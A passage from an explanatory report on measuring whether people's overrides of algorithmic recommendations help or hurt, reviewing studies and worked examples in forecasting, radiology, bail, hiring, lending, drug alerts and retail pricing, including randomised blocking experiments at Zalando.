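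Feddersen's own experiment tested whether explaining the forecast would discourage needless changes. The analysis covered 230 online workers, who each reviewed 14-day forecasts, based on real Walmart sales, for three food products. One group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw how the model had built it from a general sales level, weekly and yearly patterns, and events such as holidays. A third group could change those components directly. No participant had extra information about the products.

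| What participants saw | Forecasts adjusted | Error relative to the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 |
| Forecast and its components | 78% | 1.05 |
| Components they could change | 62% | 1.08 |

On average, adjustments made the forecasts 5–8% less accurate, and the differences between the three groups' errors were not statistically significant. Participants who could change the components adjusted the fewest forecasts but made some of the most extreme changes, because changing one weekday's effect alters every forecast for that weekday. Participants who saw no explanation were the most satisfied with their forecasts.

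The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would adjust forecasts in ordinary work, because participants earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing for making it worse. Even so, they substantially improved the forecasts for one product, where the model was visibly too low. On average, adjustments improved forecasts only where the model had done worse than simple exponential smoothing.

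### Testing yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no decision has no size, so the slope test doesn't suit it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such decisions in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The analyst pairs cases whose recorded facts are nearly identical, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions. The analyst recalculates the total loss, then repeats the coin tosses and the calculation many times. If the expert's real decisions have a lower loss than almost all of the shuffled versions, the expert was probably using something outside the record.

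Suppose a doctor sees two patients with the same recorded facts, admits one and sends the other home. If only one of them needed to be in hospital, the doctor was either right about both or wrong about both. A doctor with no further information would be right in about half of such pairs, and would be right in at least 15 out of 20 only about 2% of the time. Pairs with the same decision or the same outcome for both patients don't affect the result.

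Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They matched patients on the nine inputs to a standard risk score and found strong evidence that the physicians used information the score lacked. Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. Like a slope that is above 0 but may not be above 1/2, this result is a reason to look for a way to combine the two, but doesn't establish that physicians should be free to overrule the score. The matching also has to be close, or a doctor's response to small recorded differences may look like private information.

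### How much is the information worth?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to measure the value of the extra information as well as detect it. To apply it to a reviewer, an analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the AI's recommendation alone, and another to predict it from the recommendation and the reviewer's decision together. For each case, the analyst finds the best action according to each model, then compares the average payoffs, ideally on cases that neither model has seen. The difference is the value of the information that the reviewer's decisions add:

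added value of information = best payoff using both − best payoff using the AI alone

This is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the reviewer's decisions. The organisation's actual gain may be much lower, or negative. The b² term in the slope test is a simple version of the same idea. Swapping the roles of the AI and the reviewer gives the value the AI adds.

Guo and colleagues used this approach on data from people trying to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained about 30%, still less than half as much as the predictions alone.

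The researchers also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. They built two AIs with nearly equal accuracy. One used two facts that the participants saw only under meaningless labels, so it had more to add to their judgment. This AI helped noticeably more than the other only when the display also highlighted the features through which the AI was likely to add information. Without the highlighting, it reduced participants' percentage error by 6.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. With the highlighting, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

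### Radiologists who had both kinds of information

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI's predictions and, separately, with and without the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

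The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%, so the information the AI lacked was useful. The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their answers towards its predictions. The predictions improved the radiologists' answers when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made the answers worse when they were uncertain.

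To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Ideal reasoning would give a weight of 1 to their own evidence and 1 to whatever the AI added. The estimates were 0.87 and 0.26. Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value, but it can't by itself explain why the advice did harm, because moving too little in the right direction still brings a radiologist closer to the right answer. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

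Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate from the same shadow is 30%. Because that is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise their own estimate, to 72% if they give it full weight and to nearly 50% if they give it about a quarter of that weight. But if the AI's estimate is based only on the shadow, it gives the radiologist no reason to raise theirs.

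According to the researchers' model, this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 21.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's advice increased their average error by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 24.7%, they were expected to move in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 0.111. In the rest, they could have gone too far, and their error rose by 0.033. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel out, which fits the lack of an average benefit.

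### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, developed a general theory of this mistake. For squared error and some other common losses, they prove that

gain from AI advice = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The slope formula divides the gain from overrides in the same way. In the main model, the person and the AI each average several separate clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and a person who ignores it counts the shared clues twice.

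Suppose each clue has a mean squared error of 1,000 when used alone, and a person has 10 clues, giving an error of 100. A weak AI has four clues, three of which the person already has. Using each of the 11 different clues once would reduce the error to 91, but counting the shared clues twice raises it to 102, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Now suppose a stronger AI has eight clues, six of which are shared, so the overlap is still 75%. Double-counting then gives an error of 93, so the advice helps, but much of its value is lost because ideal use would give 83.

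Amin and colleagues find the same pattern at intermediate levels of overlap, in which a weak AI does harm and a better one helps. With low overlap, even a weak AI helps. With very high overlap, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. They also argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of work. If a new version of an AI draws on the same kinds of evidence as the old one, it will pick up familiar and unfamiliar clues in about the same proportions.

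Double-counting evidence can do much more harm when the event is rare. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If either flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do so using independent evidence, it is 83%. But if the AI's flag only repeats the doctor's evidence, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

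This theory assumes that people give the AI's advice as much weight as independent evidence would deserve. The radiologists gave it much less, which limited the damage from double-counting. Training them to trust the AI more, without explaining which evidence the AI had already used, could make their decisions worse.

A company can check its overrides for double-counting by estimating a separate slope for each recorded reason. If its forecasting software starts to account for promotion plans but planners keep adding the full effect of each promotion, the slope for promotion-based adjustments should fall towards zero. The slope for adjustments based on supply problems, which the software still doesn't account for, should stay about the same.

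## Measuring overrides when only one outcome can be seen

Lending has the same missing-outcome problem as bail and hiring, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends them money.

### A lender's overrides

Suppose a lender's system recommends whether to approve each loan, and staff make the final decision. In one year, staff approve 100 applicants whom the system would have refused. The system predicted that 20 of them would default, but only 12 do. Staff also refuse 100 applicants whom the system would have approved, and nobody will learn whether they would have repaid.

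The approvals look like a success. If a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default costs £6,000, the 100 approvals earned 88 × £1,000 − 12 × £6,000 = £16,000, while following the system would have earned nothing. Some of this may be luck. With 12 defaults in 100 loans, the long-run default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, and the lender loses money if it is above about 14%.

Even a real profit wouldn't show that staff are good at picking borrowers. The system may overestimate the risk of everyone it refuses, in which case staff could have chosen 100 of them at random and still seen about 12 defaults. To find out, the lender would need to know whether the applicants that both staff and the system refused would have repaid.

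The approvals also say nothing about the other 100 overrides. If D of the refused applicants would have defaulted, then

value added by refusals = D × £6,000 − (100 − D) × £1,000

| Defaults avoided (D) | Value added by refusals | Value added by all 200 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£100,000 | −£84,000 |
| 8 | −£44,000 | −£28,000 |
| 12 | −£16,000 | £0 |
| 20 | +£40,000 | +£56,000 |
| 100 | +£600,000 | +£616,000 |

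Staff and the system approve the same number of people overall, so staff do better only if the applicants they turned away were riskier than the ones they let in. Since 12 of the approved applicants defaulted, the overrides add value only if more than 12 of those turned away would have defaulted, whatever the lender earns on a loan.

Suppose the system predicted 8 defaults among the refused applicants. If that prediction was right, the overrides lost £28,000. But the system overestimated defaults in the first group and may have underestimated them among the refused applicants, especially if staff refused people because of information that wasn't in the system.

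### Comparing reviewers who receive cases at random

Some loan officers are more lenient than others. If the lender assigns applications at random, every officer gets a similar mix, so the lenient officers' results are evidence about the people strict officers refuse. An officer who approved everybody would reveal the default rate of the whole pool. Few officers do that, so an analyst plots the default rate on each officer's loans against the share of applicants that officer approved, fits a line and extends it to 100% approval.

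Suppose the system would approve 1,000 applicants. Staff approve 900 of them, and 63 default. If the line reaches a default rate of 8.0% at full approval, the whole group would have had 80 defaults. The 100 refused applicants would have accounted for 17 of these, so the overrides gained the lender £35,000. If the line reaches only 7.4%, the refused applicants would have accounted for 11 defaults, and the overrides cost the lender £7,000. Because a difference of 0.6 percentage points can turn a gain into a loss, the method needs many cases and some officers who approve nearly everyone.

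It also depends on three assumptions. Assignment has to be random, at least among officers working at the same time. The line has to keep its shape beyond the last officer. And officers have to be pursuing the outcome the analyst measures. For example, an officer who refuses builders because the bank already lends too much to them could look like a poor judge of risk.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

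In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this method to 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. Within a given shift, the court's rota assigned judges more or less at random. The judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or committing a new offence before trial. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

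A judge may override because they prefer to release more people, or fewer, than the algorithm's designers did. To separate this preference from skill at predicting misconduct, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They estimated how the defendants this rule would release would have behaved by extending a line across judges, as in the lender's case.

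An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

These shares are uncertain. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to nearly 100%, where hardly any judge would beat the algorithm. For the comparison with random release, the plausible range is about 41% to 97%.

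The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The line implied a rate of only 14.7% if judges had released everyone. (The number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.) Together, these figures imply a misconduct rate for the detained defendants of roughly

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 = 9%

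So the judges seem to have detained people who were safer than the ones they released. The estimated rate for detained defendants is fragile, because changing the 14.7% rate for the whole population by one point moves it by about six points. A more flexible curve gave a population rate of 13.5%, which would put the detained defendants' rate at about 2%, and that is hard to believe.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Different priorities don't seem to explain the result either. The share of judges who did worse was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and results were similar when they counted only violent offences.

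### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences weren't just luck. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most judges' results were too noisy to rank them reliably. An organisation that wanted to let only its best reviewers override the AI would have the same problem.

Angelova and colleagues therefore used a loose definition, calling judges "high-skill" if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges may well have done worse than the algorithm, but as a group their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. The low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

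High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. High-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that information the algorithm lacked improved the high-skill judges' decisions but added noise to those of the low-skill judges.

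Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as posing a threat to a witness. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and high-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

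Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This was the only significant result among the eight characteristics the researchers tested, and eight tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. The evidence about how judges used information is more useful because it suggests what training might change.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

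Employers seldom assign applicants to managers at random, so Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), compared managers at the same location and adjusted for differences in their applicants. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The study judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, because many left within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

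The researchers counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired one and passed over the other, who was better rated. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired over three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made the maximum of eight, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Dividing by the maximum keeps managers from looking worse just because they had more chances to make exceptions.

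Managers' average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more should have hired better people, so some exceptions probably came from bias or mistakes. Managers who made only a few exceptions may have chosen them well, so firms shouldn't necessarily ban them.

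Some of the missing outcomes were observed later, because managers sometimes hired applicants they had passed over in an earlier month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison assumes that the applicants hired later resemble those who were never hired. They may have been better, since a manager eventually chose them.

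Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would look like an override. The main result held when they kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that a yellow applicant was hired for this reason. Managers might also have chosen more productive workers who would stay for less time, but output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no better when managers overrode recommendations more often.

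In the bail study, by contrast, how often judges overrode the algorithm did not predict how well they performed. So the hiring result doesn't justify assuming that the people who override most in other jobs override badly.

### Showing the recommendation at random

An organisation can also hide the recommendation in a random half of cases. Suppose the lender tries this, with the following results:

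| Per 1,000 applications | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 655 |
| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 65 |
| Refused | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because the lender split the applications at random, both halves should contain about the same number of good borrowers. Staff who saw the recommendation approved 25 more good borrowers, so they refused about 25 fewer. They also approved five fewer people who defaulted. Seeing the recommendation therefore prevented about 30 mistakes per 1,000 applications, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

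*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommends one or the other, and the researchers randomised whether the judge saw it. They analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

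The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but made no significant difference to the number of mistakes, whether the mistake was requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new offence or releasing someone who did.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This could be false if the judge told defendants about the recommendation. The method also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in later ones. If the judge learned from the PSA, the two groups of cases would become more alike and the trial would understate the PSA's effect. The researchers defined mistakes by what people would do if released without cash bail, so they did not examine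 whether bail would have changed anyone's behaviour.

A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the reviewer new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because they changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

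### What the trial could say about overrides

To measure the value of the overrides rather than the advice, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to compare the judge's decisions with those the PSA would have made alone, even though the PSA never decided a case by itself.

When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the researchers could see whether that person committed a new offence. When the PSA recommended release and the judge required bail, they couldn't see what would have happened if the person had been released without bail. When the judge and the PSA agreed, following the PSA would not have changed the decision. The researchers therefore needed bounds only for the second group, which was fairly small because the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision when the two differed.

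The bounds showed that the PSA alone would have required needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, but the difference in missed offences was unclear. The researchers could conclude that the judge's unaided decisions were better overall only if they treated a needless bail order as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new offence. Someone who thinks the new offence is worse would get no clear answer from these data, although the PSA was not found to be better at any weighting the researchers tried.

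This seems to contradict the bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm. But the two studies used different tools in different places, and they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so the algorithm couldn't do worse than the judge by being too harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations without adjusting them. A tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. If that is true of the PSA, adjusting its cutoff might achieve much of what the overrides do.

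### Asking experts to review a sample

The lender could instead ask experienced underwriters to assess a random sample of the refused applications. They shouldn't know what the system recommended, what staff decided or what happened afterwards, since any of these could influence them. The lender should also mix in some approved applications whose outcomes it knows. If the underwriters can't tell which of those borrowers defaulted, the lender shouldn't give much weight to their assessments of the refused applications.

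This approach assumes that the experts are more reliable than the people they are checking, and that the file contains what those people knew.

Medical researchers have often used expert review, though usually not blind, to study drug alerts, which prescribing software gives when an order looks unsafe. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. Experts typically judged an override appropriate if the clinician's stated reason met agreed criteria and the patient's notes supported it.

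The results varied widely. In one study of intensive care, experts judged none of the overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate, while experts in another judged 84% appropriate. The alerts and patients may have differed, but the experts may also have used different criteria.

Experts in the same study usually agreed with each other, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria identified harmful overrides. Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether the drugs harmed patients. All five reported more harm after inappropriate overrides, which gives some support to the experts' judgments. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of 69 studies on whether the alerts work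 reported patient outcomes.

Results also depend on which clinicians are sampled. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68% of 496 overrides in primary care were appropriate, but the researchers took them from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure may not apply to other clinicians.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from a hospital emergency department in Seoul, including some that the log recorded as accepted. They judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but the rate was this high because most alerts should have been ignored. Only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and the doctors wrongly overrode 15 of those.

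The reviewers also found overrides that the log had missed because doctors often cancelled an order after an alert and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. The log listed 200 overrides, but the reviewers found 355 in the patients' records. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so these rates don't describe the whole department. Agreement between the reviewers was much weaker here, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. Kappa can be low when nearly every case gets the same rating, but the few disputed cases may matter most.

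Expert review can miss good overrides because the expert can't see reasons that aren't in the file. A loan officer, for example, may have seen a new employment contract and forgotten to record it. Expert review can also miss bad overrides if the experts share the staff's mistakes. A panel of bail judges might well have agreed that an out-of-state address was a good reason to detain someone. Experts who read only the stated reason can also be too generous. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for overriding a drug alert, but it justifies the override only if somebody then monitors the patient.

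### Using bounds

Worst-case bounds require no assumption about the people whose outcomes are missing. The analyst calculates the result twice, first as if all the missing outcomes would have been bad, then as if none would. Apart from sampling error, the true answer must lie between the two results, but the range can be too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues calculated such bounds without using the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

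Weaker assumptions generally lead to weaker conclusions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan studied a different set of bail cases, assumed less about what judges were trying to achieve, and concluded only that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't conflict with the 90% figure, which measures something different and rests on stronger assumptions.

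The lender's bounds run from −£84,000 to +£616,000. It could narrow them by assuming that staff are no worse than chance at choosing whom to refuse. The refused applicants would then be at least as risky as the 900 whom both staff and system approved, 7% of whom defaulted, and the lower bound would rise to −£35,000. Even this assumption may not hold, since the bail judges seem to have detained people less risky than those they released.

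The lender could use its past default rates to set the upper bound. If the worst group of borrowers it has ever accepted defaulted at 30%, the refused applicants probably wouldn't have done worse, which lowers the upper bound to +£126,000. The range still includes zero. For a firmer answer, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants whom staff want to refuse, and accept that some will default.

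## Experiments that block or permit overrides at random

A lender can test its staff's overrides by approving a random sample of the applicants they want to refuse. The same approach works wherever an organisation can accept the risk of following some recommendations that a reviewer wants to override.

### Letting chance decide

The most direct experiment has four steps:

1. The AI makes a recommendation, and the log stores it.
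2. The reviewer proposes an override and records a reason, without knowing whether the override will take effect.
3. The software picks half of the proposed overrides at random and blocks them, so the recommendation stands. The other half go ahead.
4. The organisation records the outcomes of both halves in the same way and over the same period.

The result is then a simple subtraction:

value added per override = average loss when blocked − average loss when permitted

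Because the experiment blocks overrides at random, the blocked and permitted halves should contain about the same mix of good reasons and hunches. The blocked half shows what following the AI leads to, so the analyst doesn't have to assume what would have happened without the permitted overrides.

Suppose the lender's staff propose 100 refusals, and the lender blocks 50 of them and makes the loans. If 10 of those borrowers default, the loans lose 10 × £6,000 − 40 × £1,000 = £20,000, so a refusal saves £400 on average. But with only 50 loans, the long-run default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which puts the value of a refusal between about −£200 and +£1,300. The lender needs a bigger experiment to tell whether refusals save money.

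### What blocking leaves out

Blocking overrides at random measures the value of the overrides that people propose when they have the authority to override, but not the effect of having that authority. If the authority makes reviewers work harder or less hard, it does so for permitted and blocked overrides alike, so the change cancels out of the comparison. The time they spend reviewing cancels out for the same reason. The comparison also excludes the errors that reviewers miss, because they propose no override for them.

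An organisation can capture these effects by randomising the authority itself, then comparing all the cases, including those that nobody overrode.

| What chance decides | What the experiment estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each proposed override takes effect | The value of the overrides people propose | Misses changes in effort and the cost of reviewing |
| Which staff or sites may override | The total effect of the authority | Usually has few staff or sites to compare |
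| Which products staff may override | The effect of the authority on those products | Staff may neglect the other products |

The total effect can include customers' reactions. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which involving a human adviser didn't make an AI's financial advice worse and made clients more willing to take it. Randomly blocking some of the advisers' overrides would not have revealed that benefit.

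Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. All of them received credit scores and recommended credit limits from a firm called Credit2B, and a randomly chosen half also got an on-screen slider for changing the recommended limits. After the slider appeared, these companies' departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more than the other companies' did. Their loan portfolios also improved more, judged by later payments and credit scores, but the improvement in credit risk came only from lending to private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence.

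Where lenders competed for the same borrowers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future orders. An analyst who measured loss by credit risk alone would have counted this as a mistake, although the lenders may have deliberately accepted more risk to win those orders.

The lenders without the slider still had some freedom to depart from the recommended limit, so the experiment compared more authority with less. Credit2B also told the lenders with the slider, in an email and a webinar, to use it when they had private information. Some of the benefit may have come from that instruction, and a company that gives lenders the same authority without the instruction might do worse.

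### Blocking price changes at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two blocking experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further, but they always propose the same discount for every country. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

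Zalando was wary of blocking good overrides, so the researchers began with a pilot on the overrides that looked least promising. They used the company's algorithmic forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. The pilot included only the worst-ranked half.

This ranking uses the software's forecasts to judge people who disagree with the software. A manager who spots a trend that isn't in the data could therefore get a low rank for an excellent decision. The ranking might still work on average, and the experiments could test whether it did.

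The pilot covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Managers didn't know about it. Blocking their overrides raised prices by about 36%, reduced sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, and increased profit by 237%. (The paper gives the price rise as 30%, which reads a difference in logarithms as a percentage.)

The profit figure looks large partly because it is the gain divided by what the products would have earned with the overrides, which was a small amount overall and negative for one half of the sample. The results also cover only 15 days. Managers often discount products to clear excess stock, and blocking the discounts left much of that stock unsold. If Zalando later had to sell it cheaply, the true gain was smaller.

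The main experiment ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rank. The table shows the effects, with standard errors in brackets. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Effect of blocking | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| All products, with or without an override | −3.7% (2.4) | −3.6% (2.8) |
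| Products with an override | −38.1% (4.2) | −12.7% (8.5) |
| Better-ranked half of overrides | −51.2% (5.4) | −32.1% (11.0) |
| Worse-ranked half of overrides | −20.9% (3.5) | +10.5% (9.9) |

Blocking clearly reduced revenue on the products that managers had tried to discount. The effect on profit from these products wasn't statistically significant, but it could plausibly have been anything from a 29% loss to a 4% gain, so this is weak evidence that the overrides made no difference. The result is much clearer for the better-ranked half of the overrides. Blocking them reduced Zalando's profit on the products concerned by about a third, so the ranking helped identify the valuable overrides.

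The evidence against the worse-ranked half is weaker. These overrides met the same standard as the ones in the pilot, yet blocking them didn't significantly raise profit. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small. The managers' discounts also seem to have been deeper during the pilot, since blocking raised prices by about 36% then, compared with 15% for this group. A company that relied on the pilot alone would probably expect too much from blocking low-ranked overrides.

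The managers' discounts probably fell short partly because they were the same in every country, and blocking them made prices vary more between countries. Zalando could test whether managers do better when they set discounts country by country. The researchers suggest that the good overrides may have worked because they went beyond the limits that stop the algorithm from changing prices too sharply. If so, loosening those limits might achieve some of the same gains without a manager.

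Later tests at Zalando also compared human and algorithmic pricing, but they can't isolate the effect of the overrides. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) compared a new algorithm for sales events with the old algorithm's prices after staff had changed them by hand. In 23 tests across 12 countries, the new algorithm earned about 6% more profit (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 11.0%). This could be because the new algorithm was better, because the manual changes did harm, or both. A third group of products, priced by the old algorithm without manual changes, would have separated these explanations.

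*Rise of the Machines*, which reports a randomised experiment in car loans, has a similar limitation. Algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than the human process, but the experiment compared two whole processes, so it doesn't show what would happen if underwriters could override the algorithm.

### Car parts and pharmacies

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though merchants did better than the tool on products in their growth stage and worse on mature and declining ones.

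This may be because a growing product has a short sales history, which gives the tool little data to learn from, while an old product has years of data and predictable sales. The distinction is useful because a retailer can usually tell which products are growing before deciding whether to permit an override.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a later experiment at an American car-parts chain, in which Kesavan and colleagues let people adjust the inputs to the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm. Profit rose by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little historical data or large suppliers. Both experiments suggest that people add most when data are scarce. They don't establish that adjusting inputs is better than overriding decisions, because neither compared the two on the same decisions.

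*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Liang, Wang and Li, 2024) analysed an experiment at a Chinese pharmacy chain that normally set prices centrally. The chain let managers at ten stores set their own prices, within limits, for 48 non-prescription drugs. The researchers compared these drugs with similar ones that head office still priced in the same stores.

The managers changed very little for the first two months. Then they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%, and sales of those drugs fell by 7.5%. If the experiment had ended after two months, the authority would have appeared harmless. The paper reports a 28.7% loss of revenue on these drugs, but a 7.5% fall in sales at prices 5.7% higher should reduce revenue by only about 2%, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

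The losses were concentrated among less experienced managers and in stores with few competitors nearby. With only ten stores, each group is tiny, so this is a weak basis for deciding which managers to trust. In laboratory experiments, Liang and colleagues found that participants also tended to raise prices, and raised them further when they had to click to see information about demand. A company could therefore try showing managers that information without a click before taking away their authority.

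### Showing a salesperson the model's price

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, wanted to test automated pricing at an American metals retailer that sells to other businesses. They built a model of each of its 17 salespeople to predict the price that person would normally charge. They would have preferred to send the models' prices straight to clients, but the company thought this too risky and allowed them to show the prices only as recommendations.

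The experiment lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. Salespeople first entered their own price. They then received, at random, either an email containing the model's price or a similar email without it, and in both cases they could change their quote. Average profit per product line was $105.11 with the model's price and $94.16 without it, a gain of about 11%. The gain came mostly from clients accepting more of the quotes.

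Like the pretrial experiment in Wisconsin, this experiment measured the value of seeing a recommendation, but not of overriding it. Most salespeople ignored the advice. Salespeople who could see the model's price moved their own towards it on 19% of product lines, compared with 14% in the control group.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer therefore simulated full automation, using a statistical model of how clients respond to prices. Expected profit was 4.9% higher than with the salespeople's own prices, and 7.8% higher if another model chose which quotes to leave to the salespeople, who did better on complex orders. These results depend on how accurately the first model predicts clients' responses. The company could check the figures with a small blocking experiment, in which it sends clients the recommended price in a random 5% of the cases where a salesperson has rejected it.

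### Choosing what to randomise

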